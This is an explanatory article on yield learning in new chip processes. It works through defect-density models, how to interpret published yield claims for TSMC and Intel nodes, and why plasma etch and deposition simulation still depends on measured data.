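# Yield learning and defect control in new chip manufacturing processes

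## How chips are made and why yield starts low

A chip manufacturing process is a fixed sequence of operations that turns a blank disc of silicon into chips. Its yield is the fraction of those chips that work. A new process starts with a low yield, and engineers raise it over months or years by processing discs, measuring them, finding out why chips failed and changing the process. The industry calls this work yield learning. A factory spends about the same on a disc whether one in ten of its chips works or nine in ten, so yield largely determines what each working chip costs and how many the factory can ship.

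### From wafer to die

A wafer is a silicon disc that suppliers slice from a bar of 99.99% pure silicon and polish. Leading factories use wafers 300 mm across. Chipmakers build many copies of a chip side by side on each wafer. Each copy is called a die, both before and after a saw cuts it out. A wafer can hold from a few dozen to thousands of dies, according to *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, Li's (2023) introduction for ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines.

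A die consists of layers, with transistors (electronic switches) at the bottom and the wires that connect them above. Chipmakers build these layers by repeating a handful of operations many times.

Deposition covers the wafer with a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material. In lithography, the factory coats the film with a light-sensitive material, the resist, and shines ultraviolet light onto it through a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern. The light changes the resist where it strikes, and a developer washes away the exposed parts (with some resists, the unexposed parts). Etching uses reactive gases or a chemical bath to remove the film where the resist no longer protects it. Implantation fires charged atoms into the silicon to set the conductivity of chosen areas, which makes it possible to form transistors there. Polishing presses the wafer against a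 pad with an abrasive slurry to flatten the surface for the next layer.

After certain manufacturing steps, inspection tools scan the wafer for defects, and some wafers then go to an electron microscope for a closer look (Kaushik, 2026, *SemiFA*).

One generation of such a process is called a process node, and companies sell it under a name such as N2 or 18A. These names once referred to a dimension. In a one-micron process, the transistor gate was about a micron across. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* dates the point when names stopped matching dimensions to around the 22 and 28 nm generation. The gap was already wide in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, the chip industry's joint planning document, which listed the label "5" beside a half-pitch (half the distance from one wire to the next) of 20 nm (ITRS, 2013). A node name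 therefore indicates which generation a process belongs to and roughly what it competes with, but not the size of any part.

### How many steps, and how long they take

Published counts of the steps needed to make a chip differ by a factor of about ten. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes hundreds of specialised process steps, nearly half of which use plasma, an electrically charged gas. The equipment supplier TRUMPF gives more than 2,000 steps, and a 2026 press article, Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, estimates about 5,000. The counts probably differ because the sources define a step differently. An etch, for example, can count as one step or as five (the etch, a resist strip, a clean and two measurements). For rough arithmetic, 1,000 to 5,000 is a reasonable range.

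A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. Each layer must line up with the ones below to within nanometres. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and the most expensive machines in the factory. SemiAnalysis counted about 25 EUV layers in the first 3 nm process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced logic chips to other firms' designs. That was almost double the number in TSMC's 5 nm process.

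Cycle time is the time a wafer takes from entering the factory to leaving it. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites Semiconductor Industry Association figures from 2021 of about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days, or about 17 weeks, as typical at 2 nm. If a wafer goes through 5,000 steps in that time, it completes one every 35 minutes on average. Wafers spend part of the cycle time waiting in queues. They travel in batches of 25, and where a machine handles them one at a time, the other 24 wait.

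Rapidus, a Japanese start-up that plans mass production in 2027, wants to remove that wait by processing wafers one at a time at every step. It promises to take 50 days, or 15 for urgent orders, but these are targets for a factory that has not yet produced in volume. Converge Digest reports that Rapidus had working 2 nm transistors 12 days after its first batch of wafers started. Engineers can measure a transistor before most of the wiring above it exists, however, so the result is weak evidence of how long a finished chip will take.

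Cycle time matters to yield because it sets the delay between a change and its result. An engineer who alters an early step in a 120-day process sees the effect on finished chips about four months later. A team that waited for each result before trying its next idea would get three tries a year. In practice, factories run many wafers at once, and engineers test most changes on a few steps and measure the results right away. Some faults show up only in a finished chip, though, and the full delay still applies to those.

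### The arithmetic of many steps

A single particle can make a die fail. ASML describes the usual standard for a chipmaker's cleanroom as no more than 10 particles of 100 to 200 nm per cubic metre of air, and none larger. A clean modern hospital has about 10,000 dust particles in the same volume. The standard is this strict because, where wires and gaps are 20 nm wide, a 100 nm particle covers at least two neighbouring wires and the gap between them. A die can also fail because a film is too thin, a hole stops short of the wire it should reach, or a layer lands a few nanometres to one side.

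Each such fault may be rare at any given step, but the steps compound. If a process has n steps and each spares a fraction s of the dies, the fraction that survives all of them is

yield = sⁿ

With 1,000 steps that each spare 99.9% of dies, 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ comes to 0.37, so 37% of the dies work. At 99.99% per step the yield is 90%. One extra nine, a difference that nobody could see by looking at a single step on a few wafers, separates a process that loses most of its chips from one that a company can sell. Longer processes are less forgiving still:

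| Dies spared at each step | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 37% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 99.99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.999% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

The calculation assumes that steps ruin dies independently of one another. In real factories, faults often cluster, for example near the wafer's edge, so two steps may ruin the same die. That die is lost only once, which makes the true yield higher than the product of the step yields. Yield can also be lower than the product, because two steps can each stay within their limits and still fail together, as when a slightly wide wire meets a slightly misplaced contact. Neither step's own figure includes that loss. Some steps also ruin more dies than others. The formula shows how demanding the problem is, but estimating the yield of an actual chip requires other formulas, based on die area and defect density.

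Because the yields of individual steps multiply, a small share of poor steps can give a new process a low overall yield. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 steps come from the previous generation and each leave 99.99% of dies undamaged, while the 50 new steps each leave only 97% undamaged. The overall yield is then about 20%. New processes change many things at once. TSMC's N2 is the company's first process with nanosheet transistors, in which the gate surrounds thin horizontal sheets of silicon. TSMC's first 3 nm process, which added EUV layers, was hard to manufacture with good yield, according to SemiAnalysis, and arrived later than the company's usual two-year schedule. Engineers must also find the 50 bad steps among the 1,000, because the final yield figure doesn't identify them.

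### From research to mature production

Research takes the longest. In a talk reported in McLellan's *The Gargini Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2017), Paolo Gargini, the roadmap's long-time chairman, estimated that university and laboratory work takes about ten years and that an idea reaches the market after about fifteen. Industry engineers whom McLellan had heard earlier gave a similar figure, saying that copper wiring and the FinFET, a transistor with a fin-shaped channel, each took ten years to go from academic success to high-volume manufacturing. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2009) puts the first conference papers on a new device up to 12 years before the product, and the first papers on circuits up to five years before. To get out of research, a device has to work first on its own and then in small circuits. Chipmakers and their equipment suppliers also have to agree on it, because chipmakers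 can't build a factory for it unless someone sells the tools.

Development turns the chosen devices into a complete process. TSMC's annual report for 2019 records the start of work on 2 nm, and its report for 2025 records the start of volume production, about six years later. In TSMC's terms, engineers first set up a baseline, a full sequence of steps from bare wafer to working test chip. They then consolidate it, improve its yield and speed, and test its reliability. By the end, they must show that the baseline makes transistors of the promised speed and power on wafer after wafer. Customers need that stability too, because they design their chips with a process design kit, a set of files that specifies which shapes a designer may draw and how the resulting transistors will behave.

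Trial production, called risk production in the industry, comes next. Test wafers carry many small designs side by side, but in risk production the factory fills whole wafers with one real chip, in low volume, and keeps adjusting the process, according to a press report on SemiWiki. The risk is that the early wafers turn out unsaleable. Advanced logic processes typically spend 12 to 24 months in risk production, TrendForce reports. Intel's 18A was quicker. Intel announced in the first half of 2025 that the process was in risk production, TechSpot described an increase from hundreds of wafers at a time to thousands, and PC chips made on 18A followed in early 2026.

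A process leaves this stage through qualification. It must pass stress tests that simulate years of use, and customers must approve each product for shipment. The ITRS allowed one to twelve months for that approval, starting when the customer receives samples. It counted a technology as in production only after both steps were complete.

In the next stage, the ramp, the factory increases production to full capacity. ITRS expected this to take nine to twelve months for a factory going from 20 wafers a month to a capacity of 20,000. Its worked example assumed 430 dies on each wafer and a 70% yield from wafer start to finished product, which gives 6 million chips a month. At a 35% yield, the same factory would produce 3 million. Yield can keep rising after a factory reaches full capacity. TSMC described its 2 nm development as entering the "yield enhancement" stage in the same year that volume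 production began. There is no formal test for maturity, but engineers call a process mature once its yield has levelled off and the remaining work is upkeep and small variants.

Even a company that starts from another company's design still has to do most of this work. IBM announced a 2 nm process in 2021, and Rapidus agreed the next year to bring it to Japan. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* gives the timeline since then. More than 150 Rapidus engineers went to New York in 2023 and 2024 to learn the process. The pilot line started in April 2025, a prototype transistor met its electrical targets that July, and early customers received the design kit at the start of 2026. Production should begin in the second half of fiscal 2027 and reach full volume in 2028. By mid-2026 the company had published no yield figure.

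A large manufacturer works on several nodes at once, so the interval between nodes is shorter than the sum of these durations. In 2019 TSMC had 5 nm in risk production and 3 nm in full development, had just begun work on 2 nm, and was conducting exploratory studies for later nodes. Its first 3 nm process entered production in late 2022 and N2, its 2 nm process, in late 2025. Its next full node, A14, is due in late 2028. Customers therefore get a new generation every three years, although each takes about six years to develop.

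### What engineers simulate before the first wafer

Engineers do much of the design work on computers. Circuit simulators predict how thousands of connected transistors will switch, device simulators predict how current flows through a single transistor of a given shape, and lithography software predicts how light will pass through a mask and what it will print. Because light blurs fine shapes, engineers also use lithography software to work out how to distort the mask so that the blurred result comes out right, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Challenges In Scaling Chips To 2nm And Below* notes that each layer needs its own computation. All these tools depend on measurements. ASML's lithography models use data from test wafers, as Li explains, and slides by Ishimaru of Rapidus link design kits and circuit models to measured silicon, and a shortage of such data to slow redesigns. For a new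 process the relevant wafers do not exist yet, so the first models extrapolate from the previous generation. They are weakest on the etch and deposition steps, where, as Kanarik and colleagues point out, the outcome depends on countless interactions between gas, wafer and chamber wall, and where it is too expensive to collect enough data for atomic-scale accuracy. Simulations also compute the structure that engineers intended, so they leave out the stray particles, worn parts and drifting chambers that affect yield. Faster computation helps more with the weak models than with these omissions, and it does not shorten the cycle time. Even if software finishes a mask in an hour instead of a week, to take up a point of Wang's, the wafer still needs four months in the factory.

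## Estimating defect density from working chips

Before a finished wafer is cut up, a test machine presses fine needles onto each die, powers it and records whether it works. Engineers convert the count of good dies into a defect density (D0), the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre. They compare processes by D0 because the percentage of good dies depends heavily on die size. A factory using the same equipment for both gets a high yield on small phone chips and a much lower one on large AI processors. D0 largely corrects for die size. It also lets engineers use the results from one product to predict the yield of the next. Boning (2008) gives this as a main purpose of yield models in *Lec 10*, an MIT lecture on yield.

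### The Poisson model

Imagine a die of area A divided into n tiny squares. The die catches A·D0 killing defects on average. If defects fall independently and evenly, each square has a chance of A·D0/n of catching one, and the die works only if every square escapes:

Y = (1 − A·D0/n)ⁿ

This is the sⁿ formula for process steps again, with patches of silicon in place of steps. As the squares shrink and n grows, the expression approaches the Poisson model:

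Y = exp(−A·D0)

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Take a die of 8 cm², about as large as chipmakers can print, at a D0 of 0.1 per cm². A·D0 is 0.8, and the yield is exp(−0.8), or 45%. A 1 cm² die from the same process yields exp(−0.1), or 90.5%. The large die amounts to eight 1 cm² patches that must all work, and 0.905⁸ is 0.45.

To estimate D0, engineers rearrange the formula to D0 = −ln(Y)/A. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 65 whole dies of 8 cm². If 29 of them work, the yield is 44.6% and D0 is about 0.10 per cm². One wafer gives only a rough estimate because chance alone typically changes the count by four dies in either direction, which puts D0 between about 0.085 and 0.12. A batch of 25 wafers narrows that range fivefold if all the wafers have the same underlying defect density, but they often don't.

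In the Poisson model, the defect densities of separate steps add up. If 1,000 steps contribute equally to a D0 of 0.1 per cm², each adds 0.0001 per cm², or one killing defect in every 14 wafers.

### Clustered defects

Murphy found in 1964 that the Poisson model predicts far too low a yield for large chips. According to *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* by Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan, it later became clear that this happens because defects usually cluster, and a die with several defects counts as only one lost die. In an example from UMBC's *Design Verification & Testing* course notes, a wafer of 22 dies has 12 good dies when the defects are scattered and 17 when they are clustered.

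Suppose half of a wafer has no defects and the other half has 0.2 per cm², so the average is still 0.1. Dies of 8 cm² yield 100% on the clean half and 20% on the other, or 60% overall, compared with 45% if the whole wafer had the average density.

Murphy's model applies the same averaging to a smoother spread of densities. It lets the density vary between zero and twice the average, with values near the average the most common (a triangular distribution). Averaging the Poisson yield over that spread gives

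Y = [(1 − exp(−A·D0)) / (A·D0)]²

The negative binomial model uses a gamma distribution instead, a family of curves whose width engineers can adjust to fit their data. The result is

Y = (1 + A·D0/α)^(−α)

where α is the cluster parameter. A small α means strong clustering, and as α grows the formula approaches the Poisson model. The table applies all three models to the two dies at a D0 of 0.1 per cm², with α = 2, a value that an exercise on MIT OpenCourseWare also uses.

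| Model | 8 cm² die | 1 cm² die |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 45% | 90.5% |
| Murphy | 47% | 90.6% |
| Negative binomial, α = 2 | 51% | 90.7% |

The choice of model hardly matters for the small die, but for the large one it changes the predicted yield by six percentage points. It also changes the D0 that engineers calculate from the large die's yield. The wafer with 29 good dies out of 65 has a D0 of 0.10 under the Poisson model, 0.11 under Murphy's and 0.12 under the negative binomial. Two companies that report 0.10 and 0.12 using different models may therefore have equally clean processes.

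Engineers can estimate α from the number of defects on each die. If the mean is m and the variance is v, then α = m²/(v − m). When defects are scattered evenly, the variance equals the mean, and a larger variance is a sign of clustering. For example, a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1.12 give α = 2. Bogdanov and colleagues put typical values of α between about 0.3 and 7, and regard clustering as negligible above 4 or 5. As α rises from 0.3 to 7 with D0 unchanged, the yield of the 8 cm² die falls from 68% to 47%.

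The negative binomial has long been a standard choice. The US industry's roadmap adopted it in 1997, according to Semiconductor Digest, and designers still use it. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors*, Du, Huang and Zardini (2026) enter D0 and α as ranges, so that their method returns the probability of getting a required number of good chips for a given budget. This is sensible when planning for a new process, because both values are uncertain. The formula is less suitable for very large dies because its usual form requires defect clusters to be bigger than the die. Bogdanov and colleagues note that chips of around a square inch (6.5 cm²) may not meet this requirement. They describe variants that divide the die into blocks, but these need more data to fit.

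### Critical area

Whether a particle ruins a die depends on the particle's size and where it lands. Boning explains that a conducting particle that bridges two wires usually causes a short circuit, but does no harm if both wires belong to the same connection. Engineers account for size and position with the critical area, the part of a layout where the centre of a defect of a given size must fall to cause a fault.

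In a layer of parallel wires 20 nm wide with 20 nm gaps, a round conducting particle 15 nm across cannot bridge a gap, so its critical area is zero. A 30 nm particle bridges a gap if its centre lands in the middle 10 nm. The pattern repeats every 40 nm, so the critical area is a quarter of the layer. For particles 60 nm or wider, it is the whole layer. Engineers calculate the expected number of killing defects by multiplying the critical area for each particle size by the density of particles of that size and adding up the results. Small particles are much more common than large ones, so each reduction in gap width makes the layout vulnerable to a more common size of particle.

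D0 therefore depends on both the layout and the factory. Suppose every particle is 30 nm across and, on average, 0.4 land on each square centimetre. The layout above has a D0 of 0.1, and an 8 cm² die yields 45%. If the designer can widen the gaps to 25 nm without enlarging the die, the critical area falls to a ninth of the layer, and the yield rises to 70% in the same factory. Real dies have many layers and a mix of particle sizes, so such a change usually raises yield by less.

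### Repaired and partly working dies

The formulas so far count a die as lost if it has a single killing defect, but designers can make many dies work despite one. Memory is the easiest part to protect because it consists of millions of identical cells, which are packed more tightly than anything else on the chip. Designers add spare rows and columns, and when a test finds a faulty cell, the factory permanently programs the die to use a spare instead. Repair fails if a die has more faulty rows than spares, or if a defect hits the circuits that switch the spares in.

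Suppose that half of the 8 cm² die is memory that can tolerate any two defects. At a D0 of 0.1, the memory half works on 99% of dies instead of 67%, and the yield of the whole die rises from 45% to about 66%.

Processors with many identical cores (units that each run calculations independently) allow something similar. The manufacturer switches off the faulty cores and sells the die as a product with fewer cores. If cores fill 6 of the 8 cm² and the product allows two faulty cores, about 80% of the dies are fit for sale, although only 45% are free of defects. Putting the 80% into the Poisson formula as if it were an ordinary yield would give a D0 of 0.03, less than a third of the true value.

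Yield also depends on the minimum speed a company accepts, so lowering that minimum would raise the reported yield from the same wafers. Boning gives an example in which 100 chips go through final testing and only 30 reach customers, sorted into 400, 350 and 300 MHz grades at different prices. The rejects include chips that do not function at all, chips with memory beyond repair, and chips that work but run slower than 300 MHz.

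### How to read a published yield

A yield percentage is of little use in judging a process unless the reader also knows the die size, what counts as a working die, and whether the die is a product or a memory test chip. Press reports often leave out all three. In December 2024, TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Trial Yield Reportedly Exceeds 60%* relayed reports of a yield above 60% for TSMC's N2 and a rumour of less than 10% for Intel's 18A. Pat Gelsinger, who had just left his post as Intel's chief executive, called the rumour false. He also objected to judging the health of a process by a yield percentage without a die size, because large dies yield less than small ones.

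TechSpot reports that Gelsinger had given a defect density of less than 0.4 per cm² for 18A that September. Ian Cutress, an analyst cited in HotHardware's *Former Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger Sets The Record Straight*, calculated that at exactly 0.4, a die of 858 mm², the largest that a lithography machine can normally expose at once, would yield 8%. Murphy's model gives the same figure, while the Poisson model gives 3% and the negative binomial model with α = 2 gives 14%. Tom's Hardware calculated a yield of 68% at the same density for an Apple phone processor of about 1 cm², so the yield reported for the same process could have been 8% or 68% depending on the die size. Tom's Hardware also noted that spare circuits would raise the share of chips fit for sale.

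The N2 figure is just as hard to interpret. By the Poisson model, a 60% yield means a D0 of 0.51 defects per cm² if the trial die measured 1 cm², and 0.06 if it was 8 cm². The first would be worse than Intel's stated limit and the second far better, so the two rumours could not show which company was ahead. A published D0 is more useful, but readers still need to know which model produced it and whether it includes systematic loss, which has a repeatable cause and does not follow these formulas.

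Companies often report the yield of a memory test chip before any product exists. In July 2026 TSMC announced a yield "close to 90%" for a 256-megabit SRAM on A14, its node due in 2028 (TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)). SRAM is the fast memory that processors use for their caches. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* compares the figure with earlier ones. A14 had passed 80% by April 2026, more than two years before planned production. N2 was at just over 50% on a memory of the same capacity in April 2023 and passed 80% by April 2024, about a year and a half before production. The comparison is reasonable evidence that A14 is ahead of where N2 was at the same distance from production, because the company and the type of test are the same.

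A 90% yield for the A14 test memory would imply a much lower yield for a large processor with no spare circuits. 快科技's *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026), a Chinese press report, puts the A14 memory cell at less than 0.017 µm², a size that TSMC has not confirmed. At 0.017 µm², 256 megabits of cells would cover 4.6 mm². TSMC did not give the area of the test memory, but if it is 10 mm² with the surrounding circuits, a 90% yield implies a D0 of about 1 per cm². An 8 cm² processor with no spare circuits would then yield 0.02% by the Poisson model and about 4% by the negative binomial model with α = 2.

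These low figures are not a forecast either. Memory is the densest part of a chip, so the same number of particles does more damage there than in most of a processor, and TSMC has two more years to reduce defects. But TSMC did not say whether it counted repaired memories as working. If it did, the 90% excludes some defects and the true D0 is higher. Some working A14 dies may also be too slow to sell, since TSMC put the performance of its transistors at close to 90% in the same announcement.

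## Why simulation does not supply etch and deposition recipes

Every step in a chip process needs a recipe, a list of tool settings such as gas flows, pressure, power and time. Some etch and deposition recipes take up to two years to develop and others never reach production, according to *A Model-Based, Bayesian Approach to the CF4/Ar Etch of SiO2* (Chopra, Helpert and colleagues, 2018). A simulation that turned a desired shape into tool settings would remove most of the development work.

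Companies simulate etch and deposition, but mostly to refine designs that came from experience. In *An Introduction to Plasma and Feature Scale Modeling in the Semiconductor Industry*, a talk from the equipment maker Applied Materials, Rauf (2025) calls the chip industry one of the largest employers of plasma modelling engineers. *Science challenges and research opportunities for plasma applications in microelectronics* (Graves, Labelle and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the chip industry's reliance on experience with aerospace, where a new design typically begins on a computer.

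### From tool settings to the shape of a hole

For example, one etch makes holes in silicon dioxide, the glass-like insulator between a chip's wires. The wafer lies in a vacuum chamber, and a patterned layer protects it except where holes should form. The recipe sets the flows of argon, oxygen and C4F8 (a compound of carbon and fluorine), along with the pressure, power, temperature and time.

Electrical power accelerates free electrons in the gas, which break up the molecules they hit. The fragments include ions, which carry a charge, and radicals, which are uncharged but react readily. Graves and colleagues describe a model of this gas mixture that tracks 36 uncharged species, 16 positive ions and 3 negative ions. To calculate how much of each the chamber contains, a modeller needs the probability of every kind of collision at every electron energy. These data are fairly easy to obtain for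 collisions that produce ions, but collisions that split a molecule into uncharged pieces are among the most important and the least studied. Theorists can calculate how an electron excites a molecule but generally lack tools to predict which pieces the molecule then breaks into and how fast they move. Even for a simpler mixture of CF4 and argon, Chopra and colleagues had to collect conflicting published rates, discard the outliers and fit constants to the rest.

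The fragments then have to reach the wafer. Many radicals hit a chamber wall first, where they may bounce off, react, or combine into less reactive molecules. How often each happens depends on the wall's coating, which changes as successive wafers leave residue. A strong electric field just above the wafer accelerates ions almost straight down, and collisions with gas on the way change their energy and direction. Graves and colleagues note that detailed data on these collisions exist for only a few simple gases.

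At the surface, radicals and ions work together. Fluorine bonds to silicon, and the impact of an ion helps to release the product as a gas. Chopra and colleagues use a simple model of this. Let R be the rate at which radicals would react with a completely bare surface, and I the rate at which ions would clear a completely covered one. If a fraction θ of the surface is covered, radicals react at a rate (1 − θ)R and ions clear the products at a rate θI. In a steady state the two are equal, so θ = R/(R + I) and

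etch rate = R·I/(R + I)

This leaves out atoms that ions knock off directly. R is proportional to the sticking probability, the chance that an arriving radical stays on the surface. If R and I are both 1, the etch rate is 0.5. If the true sticking probability is half what the modeller assumed, R is 0.5 and the rate is 0.33, a third lower.

Sticking probabilities are rarely available for the relevant surfaces. Until the 1990s, laboratories measured surface reactions one at a time with separate beams of ions and radicals, and those results still guide development. But industry has since adopted new gases and materials, and Graves and colleagues describe the basic data on plasma and surfaces as generally poor. The surface also changes during the etch. *Etching-to-deposition transition in SiO2/Si3N4 using CHxFy ion-based plasma etching* (An, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which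 ions mixed carbon and fluorine into the silicon dioxide, so later ions struck a different material than the first ions did.

A final model computes the shape of the hole by moving each point of the surface at its local etch rate. That rate depends on which particles can get past the walls above to reach the point, and the walls also change shape during the etch. An error early in the etch therefore affects everything that follows.

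### Deep, narrow holes

Some memory chips need holes that are hundreds of atoms wide and tens of thousands of atoms deep. Etching slows as such a hole deepens, because fewer radicals reach the bottom. Parashar, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Analytics-statistics mixed training and its fitness to semisupervised manufacturing*, use this formula:

rate at the bottom / rate at the top = k / (k + (1 − k)s)

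Here k is the probability that a molecule entering the hole travels its full length, and s is the probability that it reacts when it arrives. Standard gas-flow theory gives k for a round hole whose side walls do not react:

| Depth divided by width | k | Relative rate if s = 0.1 | Relative rate if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 55% | 20% |
| 50 | 0.026 | 21% | 5% |

The hole's geometry determines k, but s is one of the poorly known surface probabilities. In the deeper hole, the rates for the two values of s differ by a factor of four.

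Ions also lose energy as they travel down the hole. In one simulation that Rauf describes, ions that struck a side wall became fast neutral atoms, and less power reached the bottom as the hole deepened. Deep etches already take more than 30 minutes, and Graves and colleagues estimate that doubling the ratio of depth to width with present methods could raise this to 90 minutes.

During etching, electrons arrive from many directions and collect near the top of the hole, while ions travel straight down and charge the bottom positively. The resulting field slows later ions and pushes them sideways. Bowing, a bulge in the upper part of the hole, develops when ions arrive at an angle or glance off the edge of the mask and strike the side wall. Carbon-rich deposits protect the wall, but too much deposit stops the etch. Twisting begins when a small asymmetry, such as extra charge or deposit on one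 side, steers ions towards the other side, and the hole turns as it deepens. Simulation can reproduce twisting, but it can't predict which hole on a real wafer will twist, because that depends on chance differences that nobody has measured.

Engineers can make the ions travel straighter by raising the voltage, which is already around 10,000 volts in these etches. But the spread in angle shrinks only with the square root of the voltage, so halving the spread takes four times the voltage. Graves and colleagues calculate that this would require 80 kW of power instead of 20 kW.

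### Deposition and self-limiting reactions

In chemical vapour deposition, gases react on the wafer and leave a solid film. How well the film coats a deep hole depends largely on the sticking probability, which is the chance that a fragment of a gas molecule stays where it lands. If most fragments stick on first contact, the film builds up at the mouth of the hole and can close it while the bottom is still empty. If very few do, the fragments bounce around inside the hole and coat it evenly.

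Conditions in the gas also affect deposition, as they do etching. Rauf describes a study in which silicon nitride films made with a plasma at 120 °C grew in columns when the gas flow was low. The modellers attributed this to larger clusters, which formed because the gas stayed longer in the chamber. Rauf also describes a model of titanium nitride deposition from a titanium target. To match their measurements, the researchers had to assume different sticking probabilities for nitrogen at low and high flow. A model adjusted in this way can describe the measured conditions but gives little guidance on other flows.

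Atomic layer deposition is easier to predict. The tool admits one gas, which reacts with the surface until it has used up the available sites, and then pumps out the excess. It admits a second gas, which reacts with the new layer and restores the sites. The thickness is the number of cycles multiplied by the growth per cycle, which engineers measure once for a given pair of gases and temperature. On a flat surface, the share of sites filled after a time t is

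coverage = 1 − exp(−t/τ)

where τ is a time that shortens as the sticking probability rises. Suppose engineers choose a pulse lasting 10τ. If the true sticking probability is half of what they assumed, the pulse lasts only 5τ, but coverage is still 99.3%. The same error cut the etch rate in the earlier example by a third.

Deep holes reduce this advantage, because the exposure needed to fill every site rises roughly with the square of the ratio of depth to width. Simple models can still give useful guidance. *Enhancing Conformality in Atomic Layer Deposition through Low Growth Per Cycle* (2026) combines a model of gas diffusion and surface reaction with experiments in channels too long for the film to reach the end. For every sticking probability simulated, the film reached deeper when the surface took up less material per cycle. Researchers can also infer the missing constant, the sticking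 probability, from the shape of a real film. A study cited in *Surrogate models to optimize plasma assisted atomic layer deposition* (2025) did this for the two gases that form aluminium oxide, using how evenly the film covered a structure.

Plasma versions are harder to predict, because radicals can pair up on the walls of the hole before they reach the bottom. Etching in self-limiting cycles has a similar weakness. Rauf describes a simulation of silicon, chlorine and argon ions in which etching was slow but stopped by itself at an ion energy of 25 electronvolts (eV; one eV is the energy an electron gains across one volt), and did not stop at higher energies.

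### What faster computers could remove

Computing power most directly limits the sizes and times that can be simulated. The most detailed method, molecular dynamics, calculates the force on every atom and moves the atoms forward by about a millionth of a nanosecond at a time. A 30-minute etch would need about 2 × 10¹⁸ such steps. Graves and colleagues give the usual size of a simulated patch as at most 20 nm across and 20 nm deep, while a hole 300 atoms wide and 30,000 deep has room for about two billion atoms. Models of whole holes or chambers therefore replace individual atoms with average reaction probabilities. Faster computers would allow larger patches and closer links between the models. They would also shorten calculations that occupy tens of thousands of processor cores for weeks, which is too slow for designing a process.

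Calculations could also supply some of the missing constants. Measuring every combination of gas and material is impractical, so Graves and colleagues propose calculating most of the data and checking the calculations against experiments on selected cases. The experiments would still be necessary because, without them, modellers adjust the unknown constants until the output matches the available etch rates. A model with enough adjustable constants can match almost any set of measurements and still fail under new conditions.

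Handling tool drift mainly requires sensors. A simulation can calculate the effect of a given wall coating, but someone has to find out which coating the chamber has today. Research chambers have windows and probes for this, but most production chambers lack that access, so the best data for testing models come from equipment that doesn't make the chips. Small hardware changes also matter. Plasma gradually wears away the ring around the wafer, and in a simulation that Rauf describes, widening the gap between the wafer and the ring from 0.25 to 1 mm let plasma reach under the wafer's edge. Parashar and colleagues found simulation good at predicting trends but less able to predict effects specific to one chamber or machine. Those effects are also why copying a recipe to a second chamber takes work.

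Some etches would be hard to predict even with a steady tool, because small changes have large effects. In the model of Chopra and colleagues, the number of reaction products that each ion removes is proportional to √E − √E₀, where E is the ion's energy and E₀ is the threshold below which it removes nothing. With a threshold of 16 eV, an ion of 25 eV gives 5 − 4 = 1 and an ion of 20.25 eV gives 4.5 − 4 = 0.5, so a 19% drop in energy halves the removal. The type of ion can matter even more. In experiments on silicon dioxide cited by An and colleagues, CF₂⁺ ions at 100 eV clearly etched the surface, while CF⁺ ions at the same energy began to build up a layer. More computing lets engineers run thousands of variations to find which inputs matter most, but they still have to measure those inputs accurately.

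A factory also needs very accurate predictions, because a long process can tolerate losing only about one die in 10,000 at each step. A 1% error in the predicted depth of a 5-micrometre hole is 50 nm, which is wider than the finest wires. Simulating the average hole can rule out bad settings, but a memory die has a huge number of holes, and the simulation can't show that only about one die in 10,000 will fail.

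### Why lithography is different

In lithography, factories do make production masks from simulations. The laws of optics are exact enough for this, and the necessary constants, such as the wavelength and the flaws of each lens or mirror, can be measured before production starts. Light also barely changes the optics, whereas each etched wafer alters the chamber that will process the next one.

The resist is less predictable because it involves chemistry, so modellers fit that part of the model to test wafers. Once fitted, the model applies to any pattern that the factory prints with the same resist and exposure settings. Mask corrections, repeated exposures and other techniques together let chipmakers use 193 nm light to make features as small as 10 to 20 nm. More computing power speeds up the simulation used to calculate the mask corrections. But the simulation predicts only the average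 image, and it does not prevent the chance failures that occur when chipmakers print very small features with extreme ultraviolet light.

### Calibrated and machine-learned models in 2025 and 2026

A few measurements can make an etch simulator much more accurate. In *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data*, Jia, Shah and colleagues (2026) simulated the Bosch process, which makes deep trenches in silicon by alternating between etching and coating the walls with a protective polymer. With default values, their simulator's average depth error was 82% to 85%. They adjusted eight numbers, which set the supply of ions and radicals in each stage, to match electron microscope images of 12 cross-sectioned trenches for one recipe and 13 for another. On eight further trenches per recipe, the average depth error fell to 2.5% and 0.8%, and the error in wall angle fell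 to less than one degree.

About ten trenches were enough in a separate test on the first recipe, where the average depth error was 4.3 micrometres with six trenches, 0.6 with ten and 0.5 with fourteen. Jia and colleagues searched for the eight numbers with a mix of random trials, suggestions from a language model and a fast statistical approximation of the simulator. After the same number of rounds, the combined error was less than a quarter of that from random trials alone.

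But engineers could not use the calibrated simulator to choose a recipe. Only the number of cycles and the width of the opening varied between trenches, while gas flows, pressure and power stayed fixed. Engineers had to fit the simulator to each recipe separately, so they had to run a recipe before they could simulate it well. The trenches were also at least 3 micrometres wide and at most about six times as deep as they were wide, so we can learn little from them about the narrow holes in memory chips.

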